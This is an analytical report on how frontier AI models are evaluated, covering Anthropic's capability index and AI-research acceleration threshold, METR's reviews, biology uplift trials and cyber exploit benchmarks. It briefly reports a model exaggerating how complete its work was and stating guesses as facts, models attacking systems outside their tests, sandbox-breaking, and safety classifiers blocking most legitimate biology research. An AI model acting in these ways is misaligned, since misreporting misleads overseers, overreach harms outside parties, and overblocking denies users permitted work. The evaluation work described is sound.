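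Private tests can also come closer to real threats. The institute starts from possible routes to harm, and describing those routes in detail often depends on sensitive information about attackers. Officials at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, suggested new requests and better wording for old ones in Criminal Activity, the institute's private set of 115 harmful requests. Government expertise is also useful with public tasks. Specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read o1's attempts at Cybench and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

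Some test material is too dangerous to publish. Automatically grading an open question about a pathogen requires an expert to write down what a good answer contains, and that guide could help someone who wants to cause harm. The case for keeping such guides secret is hard to rebut, however much it hinders other researchers.

Besides being open, public tests have the practical advantage that people have often tried them already. Cybench records how long the first team took to solve each challenge in competition, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The UK institute had to ask experts to judge the difficulty of its private tasks, and it said that larger and more formal human trials would have given better time estimates for its software tasks.

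The institute's internal review partly makes up for the lack of outside checks. Before it gets access to a model, the institute writes down its methods and drafts the structure of the report, and its research directors and outside advisers review both. This makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards, but it doesn't help readers tell whether o1 scored 36% or 46%. The institute could easily fix that by publishing each task's result under a code name, without revealing the questions or answers.

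The biggest gap is in biology, where the UK institute withheld its findings from both joint reports. Readers can't tell which biology tests it ran on Sonnet or o1, or how the models did. They had only the US institute's results on LAB-Bench, where Sonnet fell short of human experts on three of the five question sets and o1 on four. A year later, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models had first beaten PhD biologists on the UK institute's open questions in early 2024, months before either joint test. The two findings are compatible, because LAB-Bench concentrates on practical research tasks, and the US institute noted that models were already near expert level on many tests of knowledge. But the results published in 2024 were the more reassuring ones. The later report doesn't fill the gap for Sonnet and o1, because the institute wrote it to show trends, not to compare particular models.

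## General ability and the automation of AI research

Most benchmarks in a system card have no obvious link to weapons or hacking. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports scores for coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0's command-line tasks, for example), computer use (OSWorld 2.0), reasoning (the CritPt physics problems) and professional work (GDPval-AA's office documents). These scores are mainly for customers, but a model that gets better at programming, mathematics and long projects also gets better at building AI. If models speed up work on their successors, new abilities could arrive faster than people can test them or build safeguards. So Anthropic also combines its benchmark scores into a single number and tracks how fast it rises.

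Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach in either of two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably due to automation. In its April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one.

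### Many benchmarks on one scale

To judge acceleration, Anthropic needs a measure of progress that lasts for years, and few benchmarks do. The ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles went from almost impossible to almost solved in less than sixteen months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many benchmarks into one long scale. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. The basic formula is:

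P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *P* is the model's chance of success on a task, or roughly the share of the benchmark it should get right. *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%.

Suppose that a is 0.139 for two benchmarks, one with a difficulty of 160 and the other 170. With that value, five extra points of ability double the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. The formula then predicts these scores:

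| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark (160) | Score on the harder benchmark (170) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 155 | 33% | 11% |
| 160 | 50% | 20% |
| 165 | 67% | 33% |
| 170 | 80% | 50% |
| 180 | 94% | 80% |
| 190 | 98% | 94% |

If one model scores 67% on the easier benchmark and another scores 33% on the harder one, both have an ability of 165, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

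Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce a large table of scores with many gaps. It can compare the difficulty of two benchmarks because some models have scores on both. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. The scale therefore needs a fixed point, and Anthropic sets the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130.

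The bottom rows of the table show why hard benchmarks matter. Increasing ability from 180 to 190 adds only four percentage points on the easier benchmark, so a near-perfect score leaves a lot of doubt about how able the model is. Another weakness is that the formula treats ability as a single quantity. A model that is brilliant at programming but has poor judgement gets one number for both, which will mostly reflect whichever skill the benchmarks test more.

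### Three scores and their intervals

Anthropic has made its own version, the AECI, from its internal benchmark results. According to hugobowne, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared with those on Epoch's public leaderboard. People outside the company devised the method, but Anthropic picks the benchmarks and runs the tests, and nobody else can recalculate the result.

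The September card includes scores for three recent models:

| Model | AECI score | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

To get the intervals, Anthropic repeated the whole calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and kept the middle 95% of the results. The intervals therefore show how much a score depends on which benchmarks were included. They don't cover other sources of error, such as a prompt that suits one model better than another.

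All three intervals include the range from 158.20 to 165.46, so these figures don't establish which model is the most able. They don't show that the models are equal either, because dropping an easy benchmark might move all three scores in the same direction and leave the gaps between them almost unchanged. A better check would be how often the gap between two models changes sign across the 100 runs, but the card doesn't report this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on the blog thezvi, thinks the real errors are mostly much smaller than the official ones.

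Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* treats 1.5 AECI points as about a month of progress. At that rate, Mythos 5.1 was less than a month ahead of Opus 5, but the uncertainty interval for its score spans about seven months. So a single AECI score is too imprecise to show whether progress has sped up.

### Reading the slope

Anthropic plots each model's score against time, fits a straight line to its leading models from before Mythos Preview, and checks whether newer models follow the line. If AI is speeding up research, the scores should climb more steeply than the line.

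Mythos Preview was well above the trend line. *Autonomy Threat Models*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic estimated the new slope at 1.86 to 4.3 times the old one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, used the jump to estimate that the length of tasks models complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time, rose from about 12 hours to 87 in two months. This extrapolation assumed that the two measures would keep moving together as they had for earlier models.

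A one-time jump in scores can look like an acceleration for some time. Suppose that scores normally rise by 18 points a year. They would rise by 27 points in one year if a single advance added 9 points to the usual 18, or if the pace increased to 27 points a year. After two years, the total gain would be 45 points with the single advance and 54 with the faster pace. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, because later models had improved at about the old pace from a higher starting point.

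Even a real change of slope doesn't prove that AI is accelerating research, because more computing power or a good idea from a human researcher would also make scores rise faster. Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview jump to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though it was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

#### Faster researchers and faster research

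Anthropic also surveyed technical employees about Mythos Preview. On average, they estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that the effect on overall progress was less than twofold.

Those two figures can both be right. If a project has five days of work and five days of waiting for experiments to run, a model that speeds up the work fourfold cuts it to 1.25 days but leaves the waiting unchanged. The project then takes 6.25 days instead of ten, an overall speed-up of only 1.6 times.

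The survey figure may be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that researchers' real speed-up was about 1.55 times, and argues that a true fourfold gain would bring overall progress close to Anthropic's twofold threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its judgement on automated research.

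Counting code gives a different estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming code quality had not changed, and in all of them coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right about researchers' output, overall progress could have less than doubled.

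### METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1

Before the release, Anthropic gave METR its scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire about what its models could do and what controls the company had over them. METR interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that studies AI research and development, and compared the evidence with its own earlier findings on other models. It used its ten business days with the model, whose reasoning it could read, for three tests:

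- **Sunlight** asks an agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it.
- **Budget NanoGPT Speedrun** is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.
- **Language Model Conceptual Argumentation** tests reasoning about concepts, with a set of arguments that people have rated.

Mythos 5.1 generally did better than the public models on these tests. Its lead was largest on the speedrun, where it clearly beat Fable 5 and Opus 5. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks, in which case the result would overstate their general research skill. On the other two tests, which need more judgement, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model.

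METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than any public model and especially strong at tasks with a clear score and plenty of feedback. The speedrun result was also consistent with an above-trend rise in some of the skills that AI research needs. But METR suspected that these skills weren't enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it, because researchers often have to choose a direction before they can measure anything, and experiments are expensive. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

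METR expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably, and probably by more than Mythos Preview had. It called the assessment preliminary and gave no numerical estimate of the speed-up. It also didn't examine how Anthropic calculates productivity or progress, although it suspected that the fourfold survey figure was too high. METR was more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities because of the source it couldn't disclose, and a reassuring conclusion depends most on that part of the argument.

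Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. Its staff saw Mythos 5.1 state guesses as facts, ignore key instructions and exaggerate how complete its work was. The company thinks a model able to replace its researchers should score at least 85% on CoBench, the test that uses old faults from Anthropic's own systems, and it counted Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model couldn't replace them. Staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, but it scored slightly lower on the test. Anthropic suggested that the model might have cut its investigations short.

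### Twice the old pace

METR was already working on a much larger study when the September card came out. Between 12 August and 29 October it examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the improvement came from AI. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and spending on agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

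On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and other internal data, METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but was very uncertain about that share.

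This was a big change from September, when Anthropic saw no lasting rise in the slope. Unreleased models account for part of the change. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in its Haiku 5.5 card, and Infobae says METR's figure was higher because it included these newer models. Anthropic had also warned in the September card that its indicators lagged and might miss very recent acceleration.

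Staff estimates rose much faster than the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these informal Slack polls very little weight. People had answered them quickly, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

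There are also good reasons to doubt the index figure. METR noted that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement. METR had found Mythos 5.1 strongest on such tasks, so the index could rise twice as fast as before while research judgement improved more slowly. And if progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, an ordinary year afterwards would look like an acceleration.

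METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident about this finding.

Readers can check very little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings relied on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the cuts made METR's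 work harder to check.

That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations. AI companies do, however, give it access to models and free use of them. It has also tested models for OpenAI and other companies.

### The dispute over the threshold

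On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was an acceleration by a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish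 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result sound more settled than it was.

Four days after METR's reports, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design had tested the underlying model beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. In findings quoted by Mowshowitz, METR called the model a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, but was uncertain. Anthropic had told METR that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

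In the new card, Anthropic said a change of slope now fitted its scores better than a single jump. It estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 repeat calculations gave two or more. It still concluded that its use of the model did not double the pace of its research.

Mowshowitz objected that nobody could say this with confidence when the interval included two. The 32 runs make it hard to rule out a doubling, but they don't mean there was a 32% chance of one, because they all drew on largely the same benchmarks and share any errors in them. Anthropic had been more cautious about biology. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but still gave the model wider safeguards than it had put on weaker models.

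Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line, but described this as a personal reading of the study and of the company's policy.

Anthropic's judgement is easier to defend if only the acceleration caused by AI counts. In the September card, it had looked for a sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is a 90% increase. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone raises the pace to 1.72 times the old one. On the same assumption, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it. METR's interval also includes 2.25, so this calculation doesn't settle whether Anthropic's judgement is right, and the policy's general wording requires only that the acceleration probably be related to automation.

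METR's figure of 1.9 included an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a version of Model 3, the predecessor of Model 4. Mowshowitz considers the two close in ability, so the distinction helps Anthropic only a little.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the specified acceleration. The company said it based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, but did not say that it had observed enough acceleration from its current models. Mowshowitz agrees about the future models but thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold with the current ones.

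In the same filing, Anthropic gives a good reason for acting on a forecast, admitting that in the past it has recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

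## Biology and chemistry tests

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the test would mean making one. Developers instead test parts of the work, such as fixing a failed experiment or predicting how a protein will behave, and judge what the results mean for the whole task. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used five automated tests, all made with help from outside organisations.

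| Test | Result that Anthropic counts as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| DNA screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 pathogens |
| RNA sequences (Dyno) | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Passed on prediction and design |
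| Virus shells (Dyno) | Average above that of a public protein model | Passed |

None of the five tests covers chemistry. To assess the risk from chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on experts who worked with the model. Chemistry benchmarks do exist, such as the AI Security Institute's private set of questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote this test to measure troubleshooting. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions test academic facts, while much laboratory work is interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, and deciding what to do next. People learn this tacit knowledge more from colleagues than from textbooks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. The questions leave out explicitly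 hazardous material.

SecureBio uses a multiple-response format, in which a model must select every correct answer. If a question had five true-or-false statements, random guessing would get it right one time in 32.

The experts' average of 0.221 also reflects how hard the questions are. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them when compared on the same questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, which is 2.6 times the experts' average, but it still got 42% of the questions wrong. A person who needs its help may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

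*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports top scores of around 52% and concludes that the test is far from saturated. The test can still rank models, but it can no longer show that a new frontier model falls below Anthropic's cutoff, because that cutoff is the experts' average, which leading models passed in 2025.

### Longer virology tasks

Anthropic developed the two long-form tasks with SecureBio and the companies Deloitte and Signature Science. The model acts as an agent and must plan the whole of a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. This is closer to the misuse people fear than a set of separate questions, though the model still produces only a plan.

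Mythos 5.1 passed the 0.80 cutoff on both tasks, narrowly on the first. But older models had already scored between 0.79 and 1.00, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the April card for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 is newer and generally stronger, yet it scored in the lower part of that range on the first task and near the middle on the second. Refusals may have lowered its scores, since Anthropic found that they did so on this group of tests. Either way, the tasks no longer seem to reflect general ability.

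### A test that Anthropic plans to retire

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In SecureBio's DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test, a model must design fragments that would pass this screening and still assemble into a virus. The test covers ten pathogens, and a grader checks each design against five criteria.

Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, well short of even Anthropic's "low concern" level. However, Anthropic doesn't trust the grader, which can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never produce a functioning virus. Both low and high scores are therefore weak evidence of real ability. Building the designs would show whether they work, but the test is meant to help prevent anyone from building them. Anthropic reported the September result for completeness and intends to drop the test from later cards.

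### Designing sequences with Dyno

Dyno Therapeutics can grade models against real measurements because its tasks use sequences it has studied for other purposes. In the first task, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score for its performance in an experiment, but is not told what the experiment measured. The model has to predict the scores for a second group of sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible.

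Anthropic reports the prediction score as a Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted order with the true one. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of sequences and *d* is the difference between a sequence's predicted rank and its true rank. A perfect ranking scores 1. If a model ranks five sequences and swaps two neighbours, the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

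Since 2018 Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Dyno asked them to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and the models got two hours of tool use, so the comparison is fairly even. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of these people on design and the 90th on prediction. One attempt beat the best person on prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in that job market, which seems to overstate the design result.

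In a variant of the test, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had gained little or nothing on overall prediction. Laboratory projects also involve repeated trial and error, so learning from earlier attempts could matter more than the score on a first attempt.

The second task concerns the protein shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model sees 1,000 altered versions of the shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble properly. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen working version gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's cutoff is the score of ESM-2, a public model trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5.1 beat that score by reasoning alone, without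 access to ESM-2 or any training data. The task has no human baseline.

Anthropic calls both Dyno tasks early indicators, "necessary but insufficient". Predictions alone are not enough to enhance a pathogen or improve a gene therapy.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A benchmark result is clearest when the model fails. If a weapon project needs expert troubleshooting and the model can't troubleshoot, it can't help with that part of the project. This argument works only if the skill is necessary and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. A failure caused by refusals, poor tools or a faulty grader doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

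A high score removes one reason for reassurance, but it doesn't show that a novice could complete a project with the model's help. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each, so their chance of finishing is about 3%. A model that makes one step certain raises that chance to only about 6%, even though it would get a perfect score on a test of that step.

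*ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of biology tests for AI agents, recommends tasks that match successive steps on a route to harm, so that testers can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole route. The estimate would still leave out the physical steps.

Anthropic bases its treatment of CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, on the difficulty of ruling out danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* records that Anthropic couldn't rule out CB-1 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and adopted the safeguards as a precaution. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than the models Anthropic had already treated this way, so a benchmark was unlikely to rule out CB-1 for it. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 the same way later in September.

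The precaution also restricts legitimate users. The classifiers on Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, although they block about 40% fewer biology requests than those on Fable 5.1.

### Experts and tabletop exercises

CB-2 is the threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic can't write an answer key for new ideas, and assuming every model meets the threshold would mean imposing stronger restrictions without much evidence. It therefore asks experts to work with the model and judge the results.

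In the red-teaming sessions, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 means it offers insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third chemist gave it 0.

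The experts rated their scenarios largely feasible. Anthropic also had some of its STEM fellows try a similar exercise, and reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. The difference suggests that much of the quality came from the experts, though the groups were too small to measure how much.

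Reviewers also found guessed numbers and errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such mistakes more often. A multiple-choice test can measure how often the model answers wrongly, but not whether a user would notice.

A tabletop exercise with Frontier Design Group, an outside company, produced less reassuring evidence. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

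This is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, but there are two reasons not to read it as a crossing. A plant-disease specialist with a PhD isn't necessarily one of the few world leaders in the field. And no team worked without the model, so the generalists might have done nearly as well anyway. (Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but that is only their opinion.)

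Anthropic used larger exercises for Mythos 5.2 in November. In the extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that Anthropic hadn't explained what result would have changed its mind. Without a standard fixed in advance, a model could pass the threshold through a series of modest improvements without any single test seeming decisive.

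Anthropic has also updated the threshold, a policy change listed in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues that the revised threshold is strictly harder to reach because it counts only the ability to replace world-leading specialists. The review points out that attackers also face many smaller barriers. If the review is right, a model could become much more dangerous by lowering several of these barriers without ever matching a top specialist.

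### Other developers' tests

Other developers use many of the same outside tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the tests OpenAI was using in August 2025, some of which SecureBio helped provide. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with pathogens that experts selected, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers basic laboratory methods. World-class Biology has 70 open-ended questions on things that only a few experts know.

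OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA, a public test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, to require short written answers. It compared models' results with 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Anthropic compares its virology scores with the average expert, a lower standard, so "better than experts" can mean different things in the two companies' documents. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI collected procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that weren't online, which reduces the risk of contamination.

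Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks, meaning closed questions with automatic grading, made up around 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Epoch AI defends such questions as the only tests that are easy to compare across companies and over time. It also notes that readers can study sample questions, while developers often publish too little about other kinds of test for anyone to interpret the results. Outsiders cannot interpret Anthropic's red-teaming scores, for example, because they have no way to judge what the experts saw.

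SecureBio's public dashboard covers models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, and shows that frontier models have passed the human expert baselines. SecureBio also tests models before release. In one report on such a test, an unreleased version of a model scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other model SecureBio had tested.

Beam was among the best models on the virology test's text-only questions, where experts averaged 21.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, treats this result as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

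### Whether the scores predict real help

Uplift trials can check this, but many also assess only written work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that people helped by Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a laboratory protocol as people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. In the Mythos Preview trial that *Section 2* summarises, the average was 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using the model as an agent, a ratio of about 2.5. All of these trials measured the quality of a plan that nobody had to carry out.

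Novices also score much higher on the benchmarks themselves when they can use language models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, which was better than the average expert. The exception was a long-form virology test for which all participants received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them scored 0.534, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other tests, much of the models' benefit may have come from finding the right source.

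*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes this kind of help from "real uplift", which gives a novice the practical skill to perform a complex procedure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of real uplift, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

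In the trial, four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access. By then, models had outscored PhD biologists on the AI Security Institute's private questions, and o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outscored most of the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

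The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

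The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, though. Success was so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

Still, the trial's participants were close to the people CB-1 describes. Most were undergraduates, and about four-fifths were from scientific or technical fields. One of the models they could use was Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under CB-1 safeguards a month before the trial began. The results suggest that Anthropic applied the safeguards before such models gave novices much practical help in the laboratory, but they don't rule out substantial help.

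## Cyber tests, from single flaws to whole networks

In a cybersecurity test, a model can carry out the dangerous act itself, which biology tests have to stop short of. An attack on a copy of a program works much as it would on the original, and software can check whether the attack succeeded. Cyber scores therefore measure dangerous ability more directly than scores on virology questions do, though most of the targets are easier to attack than a well-defended company. A model that attacks targets for a test may also attack something outside it, as models from at least three companies did in 2026.

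### From puzzles to real software

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) starts its history in February 2025, when the company ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench's 40 hacking challenges. Whoever writes such a challenge plants a weakness and knows it can be solved.

CyberGym instead uses real software, with 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects. Lee and Brumley explain in their paper on ExploitBench that a model passes mainly by producing an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. A crash shows that the model has reached the flaw, but an attacker usually wants more, such as running commands on the victim's machine. Anthropic still used CyberGym for Mythos 5, but by September it had retired it from its system cards as saturated.

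By April 2026, Anthropic had found no public benchmark for building working attacks that was hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview, so it had the model look for zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and build attacks that exploited them. The results were good evidence that the model was dangerous, but a poor way to compare it with other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Sceptics could point to this, but two models can get similar scores on nearly saturated benchmarks even if one is far ahead.

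### Turning a flaw into an attack

ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards, and both start roughly where CyberGym stopped. In ExploitGym, the model receives an input that already triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit, a working attack.

The 16 steps of ExploitBench fall into five tiers. In the first, the model's input reaches the faulty part of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In the second, the input makes the program misbehave or crash. The third tier requires the model to gain some control over memory inside V8's protective barrier, the fourth to get past that barrier, and the fifth to run its own code. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who gets that far with any one of these flaws.

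Each attempt ends after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a spending cap would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise models on slow servers. ExploitGym does use a time limit, and under the two-hour version some models got about eight times as many turns as others.

In May, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw, and only with OpenAI's own command-line program instead of the standard software. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had reached the top step in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Half of the runs were plain attempts, five for each flaw. In the other half, the software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early, which raised the average only from 11.80 steps to 12.61. The May figure counts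 flaws and the September figure counts runs, so they don't show how much the newer model improved.

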